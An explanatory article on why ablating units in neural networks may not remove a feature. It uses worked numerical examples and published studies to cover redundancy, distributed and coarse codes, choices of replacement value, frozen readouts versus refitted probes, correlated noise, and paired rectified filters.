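# Why silencing units in a neural network may not remove a feature

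## Units, features and what counts as removing one

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Jacob Hilton and colleagues edited a game-playing neural network so that its later layers received almost nothing from the channel that responds to buzzsaws, an obstacle in the game. The edited agent still mostly avoided them. Buzzsaws ended about 13 percent of its levels, compared with 32 percent for the unedited agent when the buzzsaws were invisible.

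In an ablation, researchers disable one part of a trained network, leave the rest unchanged, and measure what changes in the network's behavior. The usual interpretation, that a part matters for a task if and only if the network gets worse at the task without it, is often wrong. A network small enough to work through by hand can show why.

### A network of three channels

A neural network consists of layers of units, and each unit produces a number, its activation, for a given input. A unit in the next layer multiplies each incoming activation by a weight learned in training, then adds up the products and a constant. Most networks then apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In a convolutional layer, the kind most used for images, a unit is a whole channel, which applies one small learned filter at every position and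 so has one activation per position.

Suppose an image is a strip of five pixels with brightness 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, which form a bright bar on a dark background. Each of three channels takes two neighbouring pixels as input at a time, which gives four positions.

| Channel | Weights on the two pixels | Raw values | After ReLU | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising edge | −1, +1 | 0, 2, 0, −2 | 0, 2, 0, 0 | 2 |
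| Falling edge | +1, −1 | 0, −2, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 2 |
| Brightness | ½, ½ | 0, 1, 2, 1 | 0, 1, 2, 1 | 2 |

One unit in the next layer, the bar unit, adds the three maxima with a weight of 1 each and subtracts 3. For the bar, the sum is 2 + 2 + 2 − 3 = 3. For a blank strip, the sum is −3, which the ReLU turns into 0. Suppose the agent jumps whenever the bar unit is above 0.

If we silence the rising-edge channel by setting all its activations to 0, the bar unit gets 0 + 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, and the agent jumps as before. If we also silence the falling-edge channel, the sum is −1 and the agent runs into the bar.

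"Pooling" has two meanings in this field, and the example contains both. Spatial pooling combines the values within each channel. The example takes their maximum, while other networks use the mean (1 for the brightness channel) or the root of the summed squares (√6, about 2.4), known as L2 pooling. The bar unit also pools, by summing across different channels. Only this pooling over units can make up for a lost channel, because spatial pooling never mixes channels, and the maximum of the lost channel's four zeros is zero.

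"Rectification" is in the first place what the network's own ReLU does, as when the rising-edge channel computes −2 at the last position and passes on 0. The later weights took shape during training with that function in place. An experimenter can also rectify, by setting negative values to zero somewhere the trained network lets them through, and no later weight was ever fitted to that. (On activations that have already passed a ReLU, the experimenter's version does nothing at all.)

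### Local, distributed and redundant codes

A feature is a property of the input that the activations carry information about, in this case the presence of a bar. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) distinguishes local from distributed representations, and most later work relies on this distinction. In a local representation, one unit stands for each thing represented. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many units stands for each thing, and each unit takes part in representing many things.

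Redundancy means that several units carry the same information, so the network can lose any one of them without losing the information. This is separate from whether a code is local or distributed. A local code is redundant if, for example, the network has five identical buzzsaw units. A distributed code can have no redundancy, as when three on/off units encode eight objects by their eight possible patterns. Every unit then helps encode every object, but silencing one unit leaves only four distinguishable patterns, so each object becomes indistinguishable from one other.

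Much of what interests ablation researchers lies between these cases. Hinton and colleagues analysed what they called coarse coding, where each unit responds to anything inside a large zone of the feature space and the zones overlap. The accuracy *a* with which such a code locates a point grows as

*a* ∝ *n* · *r*^(*k*−1)

for *n* units with zones of radius *r* in a space of *k* dimensions. Doubling the radius in six dimensions therefore makes the code 32 times as accurate, though each single unit has become vaguer. For ablation the factor *n* is the interesting one. Taking away one unit in a hundred costs about a hundredth of the accuracy on average. No unit is a copy of another, and still no unit's loss deletes the point.

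Exact copies can also arise under dropout, a training method that switches off a random fraction of units at each step. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) argued in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* that a network with spare capacity could become robust to dropout by copying the information in one unit to several others, though training would encourage only as many copies as the dropout fraction requires.

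One practical sign of redundancy is that two ablations together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to 94.6 percent accuracy on handwritten digits, then removed the 20 units of its first hidden layer one at a time. Accuracy fell by between 1.4 and 44.5 percentage points, depending on the unit. They found that removing units in pairs reduced accuracy by more than the sum of the separate losses, and interpreted this as redundancy. Similarly, removing either edge channel from the bar detector eliminates no jumps, but removing both eliminates all of them. This pattern does not prove redundancy, however, because a threshold can produce it even when the units carry different information.

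### Something has to go in the gap

When an experimenter ablates a component, the next layer still computes its weighted sum, so the experimenter has to replace the component's activation with another value. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, give the standard options in one notation. Write A(*x*) for the activation of a component on input *x*. Zero ablation replaces A(*x*) with 0. Mean ablation replaces it with the average of A over some set of inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with A(*x*′), the activation on another input *x*′ drawn at random. In all three, the replacement is independent of *x*. Many papers use the term "clamping" for holding an activation at a fixed value throughout the computation. Zero and mean ablation are both clamps, whereas a resampled value changes from draw to draw.

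The choice of replacement value can decide the result. Suppose the bar unit subtracted 4.5 instead of 3. The intact network then gives 1.5 for a bar, and the agent jumps. Zeroing the rising-edge channel lowers the sum to −0.5, so the agent doesn't jump. If half of all strips have a bar and half are blank, the channel's mean is 1, and mean ablation gives 1 + 2 + 2 − 4.5 = 0.5, so the agent jumps. Under resampling, it jumps about half the time. An experimenter would therefore call the channel necessary after zeroing it but dispensable after mean ablation.

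Li and Janson explain such differences by dividing the damage into deletion, which is the loss of what the activation conveyed about this input, and spoofing, which is the harm done by the replacement value itself. The replacement may give later layers false information or create a combination of values that never occurred in training. Setting the rising-edge channel to zero does both, because it falsely indicates that there is no rising edge and leaves a falling edge without a rising one, which neither kind of strip produces. To isolate deletion, Li and Janson searched for the replacement constant that does the least harm. They tested this on a task in which the language model GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with the right name. At the median component, the constant did only 11.1 percent of the damage of zero ablation, which implies that most of that damage was spoofing, and 33.0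 percent of the damage of mean ablation.

Setting a unit to zero can do less damage than setting it to another value. Morcos and colleagues found that in convolutional networks trained on the small images of CIFAR-10, clamping channels to their mean did more damage than clamping them to zero. A plausible reason is that a rectified channel is already at zero on much of its input, so zero is an ordinary value for it. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) ran the reverse test in transformers, keeping a small set of components and replacing everything else. The original prediction survived in 33 percent of cases with zeros and 3 percent with resampled values, largely because the zeros also removed components that had worked against the prediction. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes zero as an arbitrary value to the model.

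Mean and resample ablation are limited too, because they delete only what varies across the inputs that supply the replacement, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out. If every strip in the set contains a bar, the rising-edge channel has a mean of 2, and mean ablation replaces 2 with 2. Experimenters can use this limitation to test what a unit contributes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes an agent that looks for cheese, with 11 channels that seem to track where the cheese is. Replacing their activations with those from another maze left the agent's behaviour almost unchanged when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, as expected if those channels contribute only the cheese's position.

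### Four meanings of "removed"

When a paper reports that an ablation removed a feature, it may be claiming any of these:

- The unit is silent. Its activation no longer depends on the input.
- The information is gone from the layer. Nothing in the remaining activations distinguishes inputs with the feature from inputs without it.
- The rest of the network no longer uses the feature. Whatever the layer still carries about it has no effect on later computation.
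- Behaviour changes. The agent hits the obstacle, or the classifier names the wrong class.

Ablating a unit guarantees only that the unit is silent. In the original bar detector, which has a threshold of 3, silencing the rising-edge channel leaves two channels that can still tell a bar from a blank strip. The bar unit still uses both, and the agent still jumps. The experimenter could not have predicted this from the silenced channel's high selectivity. Morcos and colleagues measure selectivity as (μ_max − μ_rest)/(μ_max + μ_rest), where μ_max is a unit's mean activity for the class it responds to most and μ_rest is its mean activity for all the others. The rising-edge channel scores 1 for bars against blanks, the highest possible value, yet the network still works without it.

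One of the remaining claims can also be true while another is false. If the bar unit is rewired to read only the rising-edge channel and subtract 1, silencing that channel stops the jumps, although the falling-edge and brightness channels still carry the same information as before. The jumps also stop if the bar unit reads all three channels with a threshold of 4.5 and the silenced channel is set to zero. In that case the unit still reads the other two channels, but their sum is below the threshold. Behaviour can also stay the same after the information is gone, if the agent would have jumped at that spot anyway to clear a ledge.

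Testing whether a layer contains information and testing whether the network uses it require different methods. A refitted decoder, also called a probe, is a new classifier trained on the activity left after the ablation. If it succeeds, the information is there. The frozen readout is the set of weights through which the trained network itself reads the layer, unchanged after the ablation. Only the frozen readout's output is evidence about whether the network uses the information. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) emphasise this distinction between represented and used information in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, and cite language models that encode linguistic properties their training task does not need. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), mainstream philosophical theories count an activation pattern as representing a feature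 only if it carries information about the feature, influences behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and can misrepresent.

Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, compared units' activity with their use. Their network predicts the properties of 350 animals, and a small layer tells it which kind of property to predict. They zeroed combinations of units in that layer and scored each unit by how consistent the successful combinations were in keeping it or in zeroing it. The score had a correlation of 0.66 with the unit's activation, but many highly active units scored low. They also cite work by Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) in which a second ablation reverses the disruption caused by a first. Silencing more units cannot restore lost information, so the information the behaviour needed must have survived the first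 ablation.

### Connectionism and the lesioned brain

Hinton and colleagues ran one of the early experiments of this kind. Their network mapped 20 three-letter words to arbitrary meanings through 20 intermediate units, each of which took part in many words. After long training it was right 99.9 percent of the time. With one intermediate unit missing, it failed 140 times in 10,000 tests. The errors were typically spread thinly over several words, and no single word was lost. In 83 of the 140 failures the network produced exactly the meaning of another word, which reminded them of deep dyslexia, a condition in which a reader shown PEACH may say APRICOT. Part of this resilience came from connections among the meaning units, which let them settle together on a familiar pattern. An ordinary convolutional network has no such clean-up stage. The chapter also describes a simpler design without those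 connections, where a meaning unit switches on only if every active intermediate unit supports it, so a single missing connection can keep it off. Lowering the threshold fixes this but causes more false alarms.

Neuroscientists encountered this problem earlier. Lashley and Wiley, in *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, noted that some functions fail outright when one area of the brain is damaged, while others decline with the extent of the injury. Lashley called the second pattern mass action and paired it with equipotentiality, the capacity of intact parts to carry out functions lost with the destroyed ones (W. W. Norton, *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate*). His evidence was weaker than its fame suggests. Thomas (1970), in *Mass Function and Equipotentiality*, reexamined the retention data and found that damage to the parietal cortex produced deficits relatively independent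 of total lesion size.

The idea of population coding, that many cells carry information jointly, strengthened the case for distributed representation. Hu and colleagues trace the idea through work on neural populations from the 1980s onwards. They also report a 2013 result by Rigotti and colleagues, who could still decode task variables from activity in the prefrontal cortex after excluding the individually selective neurons from the analysis. This is evidence that the remaining neurons carried information about the task. Because the excluded neurons kept firing in the animal, the result doesn't show what the rest of the brain would have done without them.

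The analogy with brain damage is limited because an injured animal can relearn and its intact tissue can change over weeks, while a network with frozen weights can do neither. If a feature survives an ablation in such a network, the later layers must recover it within a single forward pass, from units that were already carrying it.

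## How later layers recover a feature by pooling the remaining units

In the bar detector, the agent kept jumping after it lost a channel because the next unit added up three channels and had signal to spare. Researchers often explain surviving features in much larger networks the same way. Spelled out, the explanation has four premises:

1. Several units carry the feature.
2. The ablation spares enough of them.
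3. The next layer's trained weights, which the ablation leaves alone, already give the spared units some influence.
4. Whatever follows the weighted sum still works when the sum is smaller than usual.

If all four are true, the feature still affects what the network does. Any one of them can be false while the other three are true, and simple arithmetic is enough to work out the result.

### Ten equal units

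Suppose a feature *f* is either absent (0) or present (1), and unit *i* has the activation

*a*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ*f* + *e*ᵢ

where *w*ᵢ is how strongly the unit responds to the feature and *e*ᵢ is noise with an average of zero and a variance of *s*². A trained image network usually gives the same output each time for the same image, so "noise" here means everything else in the image that moves the unit's activation. For the moment, assume that the noise in one unit is independent of the noise in the others.

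The next layer estimates the feature with a weighted sum, Σ*c*ᵢ*a*ᵢ. The estimate is right on average if Σ*c*ᵢ*w*ᵢ = 1, and its error then has variance *s*²Σ*c*ᵢ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (Σ*c*ᵢ*w*ᵢ)² is at most Σ*c*ᵢ² · Σ*w*ᵢ², so Σ*c*ᵢ² cannot be smaller than 1/Σ*w*ᵢ². Readout weights proportional to the response strengths, *c*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ/Σ*w*ⱼ², reach that limit. The best linear estimate therefore has an error variance of

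*s*² / Σ*w*ᵢ²

Each unit adds *w*ᵢ² to the denominator, so how much a unit matters depends on its share of the total. This assumes that training has found these weights, which a real network would do only approximately.

If ten units each have *w* = 1 and *s* = 1, each gets a readout weight of 0.1. The sum is then their average, and its error has a variance of 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 0.32. If the noise is normally distributed, half of all images contain the feature, and the network classifies the feature as present whenever the sum is above 0.5, it is right about 94.3 percent of the time.

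Zeroing one unit lowers the sum's average to 0.9 when the feature is present, and its standard deviation falls to 0.3 because that unit's noise is removed too. The network is right on 95.2 percent of the images without the feature and 90.9 percent of those with it, or 93.0 percent overall. The table continues the calculation and compares the frozen readout with a refitted decoder, whose threshold can also change.

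| Units zeroed | Signal left in the frozen sum | Frozen readout correct | Refitted decoder correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 93.0% | 93.3% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 87.3% | 90.7% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 74.4% | 86.8% |
| 7 | 0.3 | 56.1% | 80.7% |

Zeroing the first unit has little effect, but the gap between the two columns widens as more units are zeroed. With five units zeroed, the frozen readout almost never reports a feature that is absent, but it misses half of those that are present, because their average sum now lies exactly on the threshold. The remaining units have lost much less information about the feature than this miss rate suggests. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 would raise the frozen readout's accuracy to 86.8 percent without changing any weights.

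Mean ablation has the same effect as moving the threshold. Each unit averages 0.5 over all images, so setting five silenced units to 0.5 instead of 0 adds 0.25 to every sum, which puts the threshold midway between the two cases again. Much of the damage in the frozen column is therefore what Li and Janson call spoofing.

### One strong unit and nine weak ones

Real layers are rarely this even. Suppose one unit has *w* = 3 and the other nine have *w* = 0.5. Then Σ*w*ᵢ² is 9 + 2.25 = 11.25, and the intact network is right 95.3 percent of the time. Zeroing one weak unit lowers this to 95.1 percent. Zeroing all nine lowers it only to 92.0 percent, so an experimenter could easily conclude that the weak units do not carry the feature.

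With the strong unit zeroed instead, a refitted decoder still gets about 77 percent right using only the nine weak units. The frozen readout does far worse. Its signal shrinks to 2.25/11.25 = 0.2 of the original, with a standard deviation of 0.13, so the sum rarely exceeds 0.5 and the network misses almost every instance of the feature. It is still right when the feature is absent, so its overall accuracy is about 51 percent, close to chance.

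So information can be recoverable from a layer without the network recovering it. *Readout Representation* (2025) defines a representation by what a decoder can recover from it, whatever its causal origin, so under that definition the damaged layer still represents the feature. But whether an agent hits a buzzsaw depends on the 51 percent figure, which reflects what the network itself recovers.

With enough data, a refitted decoder of the same form should never do worse than the frozen readout, since it could settle on the frozen weights. The size of the gap between them is the informative result. In this example the whole gap comes from scale, because the nine surviving weights are still in the right proportion to one another and a threshold of 0.1 would restore the 77 percent. That the proportions stay right depends on the noise being independent.

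### Noise that the units share

Two channels that detect buzzsaws look at the same image, and a round grey object that fools one of them may well fool the other. If every pair of units has noise with correlation *r*, the variance of the sum of *n* units is *ns*² from the units themselves plus *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*² from the pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of their average:

*s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

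The second term shrinks as the layer grows, but the first does not.

Neuroscientists met this problem when they asked why animals and people don't see better than they do. Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994), in *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, note that single neurons often detect small changes in a stimulus about as well as a trained observer does. Averaging many such neurons should cancel the noise and let the observer do much better. Zohary and colleagues recorded pairs of neurons during repeated presentations of a stimulus and found an average correlation of only 0.12. Their theoretical analysis showed that even this weak correlation can substantially limit what a pool of neurons signals.

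When *r* = 0.12 in the example with equal units, a decoder reading one unit is right 69.1 percent of the time. Accuracy rises to 86.4 percent with ten units and 91.8 percent with a hundred, but it cannot exceed 92.6 percent with any number of units. Most of the hundred units therefore add very little accuracy, and a decoder refitted to fifty of the hundred is still right 91.1 percent of the time.

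Correlated noise makes the lost units unimportant as sources of information, but it doesn't protect the frozen readout, which depends on the size of the sum. Zeroing fifty of a hundred units halves the readout's signal whatever the correlation is, and with the threshold still at 0.5, its accuracy falls to about 75 percent.

The formula covers a special case in which all the units respond equally to the feature and share noise equally. A burst of shared noise then looks exactly like a small change in the feature, and no choice of weights can separate them. Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018) describe the general case in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*. The error variance of the best linear estimate is the sum of a part that shrinks as the population grows and a constant part that comes from noise along the direction of the signal. They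 point out that this noise also makes the population redundant, so many different sets of readout weights extract almost the same information.

A good readout can subtract shared noise in any other direction. Suppose one channel responds to buzzsaws and to grey objects, and another only to grey objects. Subtracting the second from the first gives a clean buzzsaw signal. If an experimenter silences the second channel, buzzsaw detection suffers and the agent starts to dodge grey rocks, even though that channel carries no information about buzzsaws on its own. *The Effect of Correlated Neuronal Firing and Neuronal Heterogeneity on Population Coding* (Zohar, Shackleton and colleagues, 2013) cites theoretical work suggesting that differences among neurons can overcome the limit on pooling, and this kind of subtraction is one way those differences help.

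Researchers still disagree about how often real populations reach this limit. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* looked for signs of noise along the signal direction in hundreds of neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice, and found that correlated noise reduced information even in samples of that size. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, reanalysed recordings of 17,631 to 21,469 neurons in each of five mice and concluded that information keeps growing without a ceiling, though more slowly than the number of neurons. Their measure, linear Fisher information, is the inverse of the best linear estimate's error variance. For independent noise, it equals Σ*w*ᵢ²/*s*². In one mouse it grew roughly as the number of neurons to the power 0.517. At that rate, losing half of a large population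 leaves about 70 percent of the information, compared with 50 percent for independent neurons and nearly 100 percent for a population at its ceiling. On either account, removing one channel from a layer of several hundred loses very little information.

### How many units carry the feature, and how many are left

The examples so far assumed that the experimenter knows which units carry the feature. In practice, finding those units is the hard part. If an ablation does no harm, many units may carry the feature, with plenty left after the ablation, or very few may carry it and the experimenter missed them.

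Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) provide an unusually clear case in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They searched ten million prompts for groups of neurons that are repeatedly influential together in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). One group has six neurons, each in a different layer, and promotes words that begin with a vowel after the article "an". In this type of model, each layer adds its output to a running total, so later layers can pool contributions from neurons several layers apart.

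Removing any one of the six barely changed the model's predictions. Removing all six moved the probability of its preferred next token by an average of 0.42; that probability had averaged 0.57 before the removal. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's first choice changed from "essential" to "crucial". Shilov and colleagues describe the group as a redundant vote.

They also ran the opposite test, keeping the six neurons and four others that are influential on a large share of all prompts, and removing all the other neurons in those six layers, which have 86,016 in total. The predictions mostly stayed the same, so the number of carriers in these layers is close to six. Removing six neurons at random left most predictions nearly unchanged because a random draw from 86,016 is very unlikely to include any of the carriers. Anyone who had tested only single neurons or random sets would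 have found no effect and could have explained this by assuming that the code was distributed across thousands of neurons.

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) similarly attributes the negligible effects of ablating single units in a language model to redundancy. It found that ablating a whole block does more harm than the total from ablating its units one at a time. Meyes and colleagues found the same pattern with pairs of units.

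The opposite pattern has been given the same name, which I think is a mistake in at least some cases.

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) examined Geneformer, a model of single cells. Ablating two features of the same biological pathway together had 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects, and ablating three had 0.59 times the sum. The paper interprets this as evidence of redundancy. But if the features could replace one another, the first ablation should have little effect and the last a large one, and here the third ablation added little. Features that act in sequence would produce the same pattern, because ablating one already disrupts the steps that depend on it. So would a measure of harm that is already close to its maximum.

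### Why training produces several carriers

The simplest cause is that a layer usually has more units than its task needs. Because the units start with random weights, many of them happen to respond a little to any useful feature, and training strengthens them all at once. The usual training objective doesn't penalise units for duplicating each other.

Weight decay, a common addition to the training objective, can favour spreading a feature across units because it penalises the sum of the squared weights. Reading a feature from one unit with a weight of 1 adds 1 to this sum, while reading it from ten identical units with weights of 0.1 adds 10 × 0.01 = 0.1.

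Dropout also favors spreading a feature across many units, because this makes the readout less variable. If training switches off each unit half the time and doubles the rest to compensate, a readout that relies on one unit with an activation of 1 gets either 0 or 2, a variance of 1. Averaging ten such units reduces the variance to 0.1.

Correlated inputs also contribute to redundancy between units. A buzzsaw is round, grey and toothed, so units tuned to different parts of it are active together, and each carries some information about the whole. But in *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues trained small networks on uncorrelated inputs and still found units whose activity was a linear combination of other units' activity, though the number of such units grew less steeply with width than in most of their other experiments. Dropout and weight decay had only modest effects on these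 trends. The scale of the random starting weights made more difference. In one image network, changing it produced fewer units that the network could do without and more that duplicated others.

Nam and colleagues add another cause, the order of learning. In their network of animal properties, tasks learned earlier tended to rely on more units. The correlation between the order in which tasks were learned and how widely the network spread them had a magnitude of about 0.75.

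None of this makes redundancy automatic. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 31. They measured how evenly the next layer draws on the 256 neurons of the first hidden layer. If *a*ⱼ is the overall size of neuron *j*'s outgoing weights, the effective number of neurons is

(Σ*a*ⱼ)² / Σ*a*ⱼ²

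which is 256 if all neurons have equal outgoing weights and 1 if only one neuron has any. With a standard training method (the Adam optimizer with weight decay), the effective number was about 154, and about 84 neurons were nearly unused. When Sager and colleagues rescaled the learning signal so that every neuron received the same amount, it rose to about 254. Both networks used the same algorithm, and their test accuracy differed by about two percentage points.

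The computation was evenly spread across neurons when the network had just fitted its training examples, and became concentrated afterwards. The learning signal increases each neuron's weights while weight decay shrinks them, so a neuron with a weak signal ends up with small weights. The calculation in which weight decay favours spreading gave a different result because it compared finished solutions with identical units and left out how an optimizer reaches them. In this version of Adam, decay most strongly affects neurons with small gradients.

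Widening the layer did not help much either. With 2,048 neurons, standard training used the equivalent of only 332. How far this carries over to other networks depends on the details of the optimizer. In a language model with 30 million parameters, the same kind of decay left 24 percent of the units nearly unused, while AdamW, which applies the decay separately from the learning signal, left 0.9 percent.

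### Weights that were already in place

An obvious objection to the pooling argument is that frozen weights cannot learn to compensate for a loss.

Later layers can appear to compensate for a silenced unit when they are only doing the same calculation with fewer inputs. In the example with ten equal units, silencing one removes its term from the sum, while the other nine keep their readout weights of 0.1.

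Sager and colleagues tested this by deleting neurons without retraining. At each step they deleted the neuron whose removal lowered accuracy the most. The concentrated network fell below 50 percent accuracy after 23 deletions, and the evenly spread one after 61. The gap was smaller when they deleted neurons at random, as one would expect if many random deletions in the concentrated network hit neurons it barely used. They also evened out the outgoing weights by a different method, which left the learning signal alone, and got the same tolerance to random deletion. In this network, tolerance therefore depended on the next layer's existing weights, regardless of how training had produced them.

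Even a perfect copy of a unit can't replace it if the readout weights are wrong. Casper and colleagues prove this with a construction they call weight balancing. Suppose we duplicate a unit that has a readout weight of 1 and give the two copies weights of 10.5 and −9.5. For an activation of 1, the sum is 10.5 − 9.5 = 1, the same as before. Zeroing the second copy changes the sum to 10.5, and zeroing the first changes it to −9.5. Losing either copy therefore badly distorts the output, even though the other still carries all the information.

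Such a network can do without the copy only after its weights are adjusted. *Removable and/or Repeated Units Emerge in Overparametrized Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) gives the general method. If the lost unit's activation was always γ times the survivor's, adding γ times the lost unit's readout weight to the survivor's weight restores the sum exactly. Here γ is 1, so the survivor's new weight is 10.5 + (−9.5) = 1. A refitted decoder would find this weight immediately, so its success is little evidence of what the frozen network can do.

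The construction proves only that such networks are possible. Weight decay works strongly against this one, since the balanced weights have a squared sum of 200.5, while two equal weights of 0.5 would produce the same output with a squared sum of only 0.5. Milder versions, such as the grey-object channel that the readout subtracts, are more plausible.

The objection is partly right when the problem is scale. After the strong unit was lost, the frozen sum carried 0.2 of its former signal, and multiplying it by five would have brought accuracy back from 51 to 77 percent. A brain may be able to adjust in this way. The model of Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues rescales the estimate after part of the brain is inactivated so that it stays right on average, because experimenters had observed this in monkeys.

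Inactivating neurons without impairing an animal's behavior may reveal little about how its brain uses them. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues analyzed data from monkeys that judged which way they were moving. Neurons in one brain area, VIP, predicted the monkeys' choices better than neurons in another, MSTd, but inactivating MSTd made the monkeys worse at the task and inactivating VIP did not. They found that the data fit two opposite accounts, one in which the brain gives VIP too much weight and one in which it gives VIP too little, so the result doesn't establish that the brain ignores VIP. In a network with frozen weights, an experimenter can at least rule out relearning, although later components may still respond differently to the altered input.

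### A weaker signal and a fixed threshold

Even with good weights on the surviving units, the sum is usually smaller after an ablation. The effect depends on how the network uses the sum. If a classifier picks the class with the highest score, shrinking all the scores by the same factor doesn't change its choice, but shrinking only one class's score may drop that class below another. An agent that samples actions according to their probabilities chooses more randomly as its scores shrink, though it may still take the right action most of the time. A unit with a fixed threshold is the most sensitive to the loss, because a signal just below the threshold has the same effect as no signal.

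*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) shows how much information about a feature can remain in a network when the input to that feature's output is below the threshold. Samanta and colleagues trained small networks to encode 16 features in four hidden units and then reconstruct all 16, with a ReLU on each output. In the main experiment, two of the features, A and B, pushed the hidden units in exactly opposite directions. They then retrained the output stage to stop outputting B, while keeping the hidden units fixed. This is retraining rather than ablation, but the result is the same as when ablation lowers the sum too far, because the ReLU outputs zero.

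They scored the B output by how often its value was higher for a random input with B than for a random input without it, where 0.5 is chance. After the suppression the score was 0.505, so by this test B had vanished. They then restored the earlier value of one number, the constant that the B output adds to its weighted sum, and the score rose to 0.815. Recovery was far from complete, since the output caught only 35.5 percent of the inputs with B at a false-alarm rate of about 1 percent.

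A larger output alone would have been much weaker evidence of recovery. When Samanta and colleagues replaced the ReLU with the absolute value of the sum, the B output became large again, but it responded more to A alone than to B alone, and its score was 0.159, well below chance. Testing for recovery therefore requires inputs without the feature as well as inputs with it.

Restoring the constant stopped working once the hidden units could change too. When they learned at the same rate as the output stage, the score after the repair was 0.501, and the score of a newly trained linear probe on the hidden units fell from 0.867 to 0.511. No threshold could have helped, because the signal from the hidden units had almost disappeared.

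The outcome also depended on the shape of the output function. With GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, the same suppression shrank the typical B output to about a twentieth of its size, but the score fell only from 0.853 to 0.851. This is because GELU has no flat stretch at zero, where a weak signal and no signal would give the same output.

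## Why rectified units can still carry the whole feature

A ReLU turns every value below zero into the same zero, so a single rectified unit loses half of its range. A second unit can hold the missing half. For any number *x*,

*x* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*)

Two rectified units can carry every value of *x* if one outputs max(0, *x*) and the other outputs max(0, −*x*), because a later layer can recover *x* by subtracting the second output from the first. When *x* is 3, the outputs are 3 and 0, and 3 − 0 = 3. When *x* is −2, the outputs are 0 and 2, and 0 − 2 = −2. Neither unit is enough alone, since the first outputs 0 for every negative *x* and the second outputs 0 for every positive *x*.

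The bar detector contains such a pair, because its two edge channels have opposite weights. Subtracting the rectified falling-edge values (0, 0, 0, 2) from the rectified rising-edge values (0, 2, 0, 0) gives (0, 2, 0, −2), the rising-edge channel's values before rectification.

### Opposite filters in trained networks

Training seems to produce these pairs on its own. Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, matched each filter in the image classifier AlexNet with the filter in the same layer that pointed most nearly the opposite way. In the first layer, the matched filters were much closer to exact opposites than random filters matched the same way. The difference shrank in deeper layers.

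An activation called CReLU builds this pair into the network by passing on both ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*) for every filter. In layers that used CReLU, the learned filters no longer came in opposite pairs. This is good evidence that ordinary networks learn the second filter to recover what ReLU discards. On CIFAR-10, a CReLU network had an average error rate of 9.4 percent, compared with 10.2 percent for an ordinary network with twice as many parameters.

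The next layer can recover the signed value by subtracting one half from the other, but it mostly uses the two halves for different things. If it only subtracted them, their outgoing weights would be exact negatives. Shang and colleagues found only weak to moderate correlations between those weights, with averages ranging from 0.13 to 0.46 across seven layers.

In deep layers it is less clear that the negative half means anything. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) compared the images that push a unit of the classifier InceptionV1 highest with those that push it lowest before the ReLU. In the first layer, the two sets were roughly colour-reversed versions of each other, such as orange above black and black above orange. In late layers they looked unrelated. People could learn to predict one set from the other in the first layer but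 not in late layers. A late unit that detects buzzsaws probably has no "anti-buzzsaw" partner, and the network may not need one.

### Four directions and eight

With two input numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, the pair identity needs four units, which respond to +*x*₁, −*x*₁, +*x*₂ and −*x*₂. The input (−2, 3) produces 0, 2, 3, 0, and two subtractions recover it: 0 − 2 = −2 and 3 − 0 = 3. If we delete the second unit, the layer produces 0, 3, 0 for (−2, 3), and also for (−1, 3) and (−50, 3). Even a refitted decoder can't distinguish between inputs that have a negative first number and the same second number. Inputs with a positive first number can still be recovered.

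Now take eight units whose directions are evenly spaced around a circle, at 0°, 45°, 90° and so on, where each unit computes how far the input extends in its direction. The input (3, 1) activates four of them:

| Direction | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| −45° | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0° | 3 | 3 |
| 45° | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 90° | 1 | 1 |
| the other four | negative | 0 |

Each active unit gives one equation in *x*₁ and *x*₂, so two active units with different directions are enough to solve for both. If we delete the 0° unit, the 90° unit still gives *x*₂ = 1 and the 45° unit gives (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/√2 = 2.83, so *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 4 and *x*₁ = 3. The same works for every input and every choice of deleted unit, because any nonzero input activates at least three units, and deleting one leaves at least two.

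Which units remain matters more than how many. Deleting every second unit of the eight is harmless because the remaining four form the four-unit layer again. But deleting only the three at 0°, 45° and 90° leaves an input near 70° with a single active unit, at 135°, whose output gives one equation, which is not enough to determine two unknowns.

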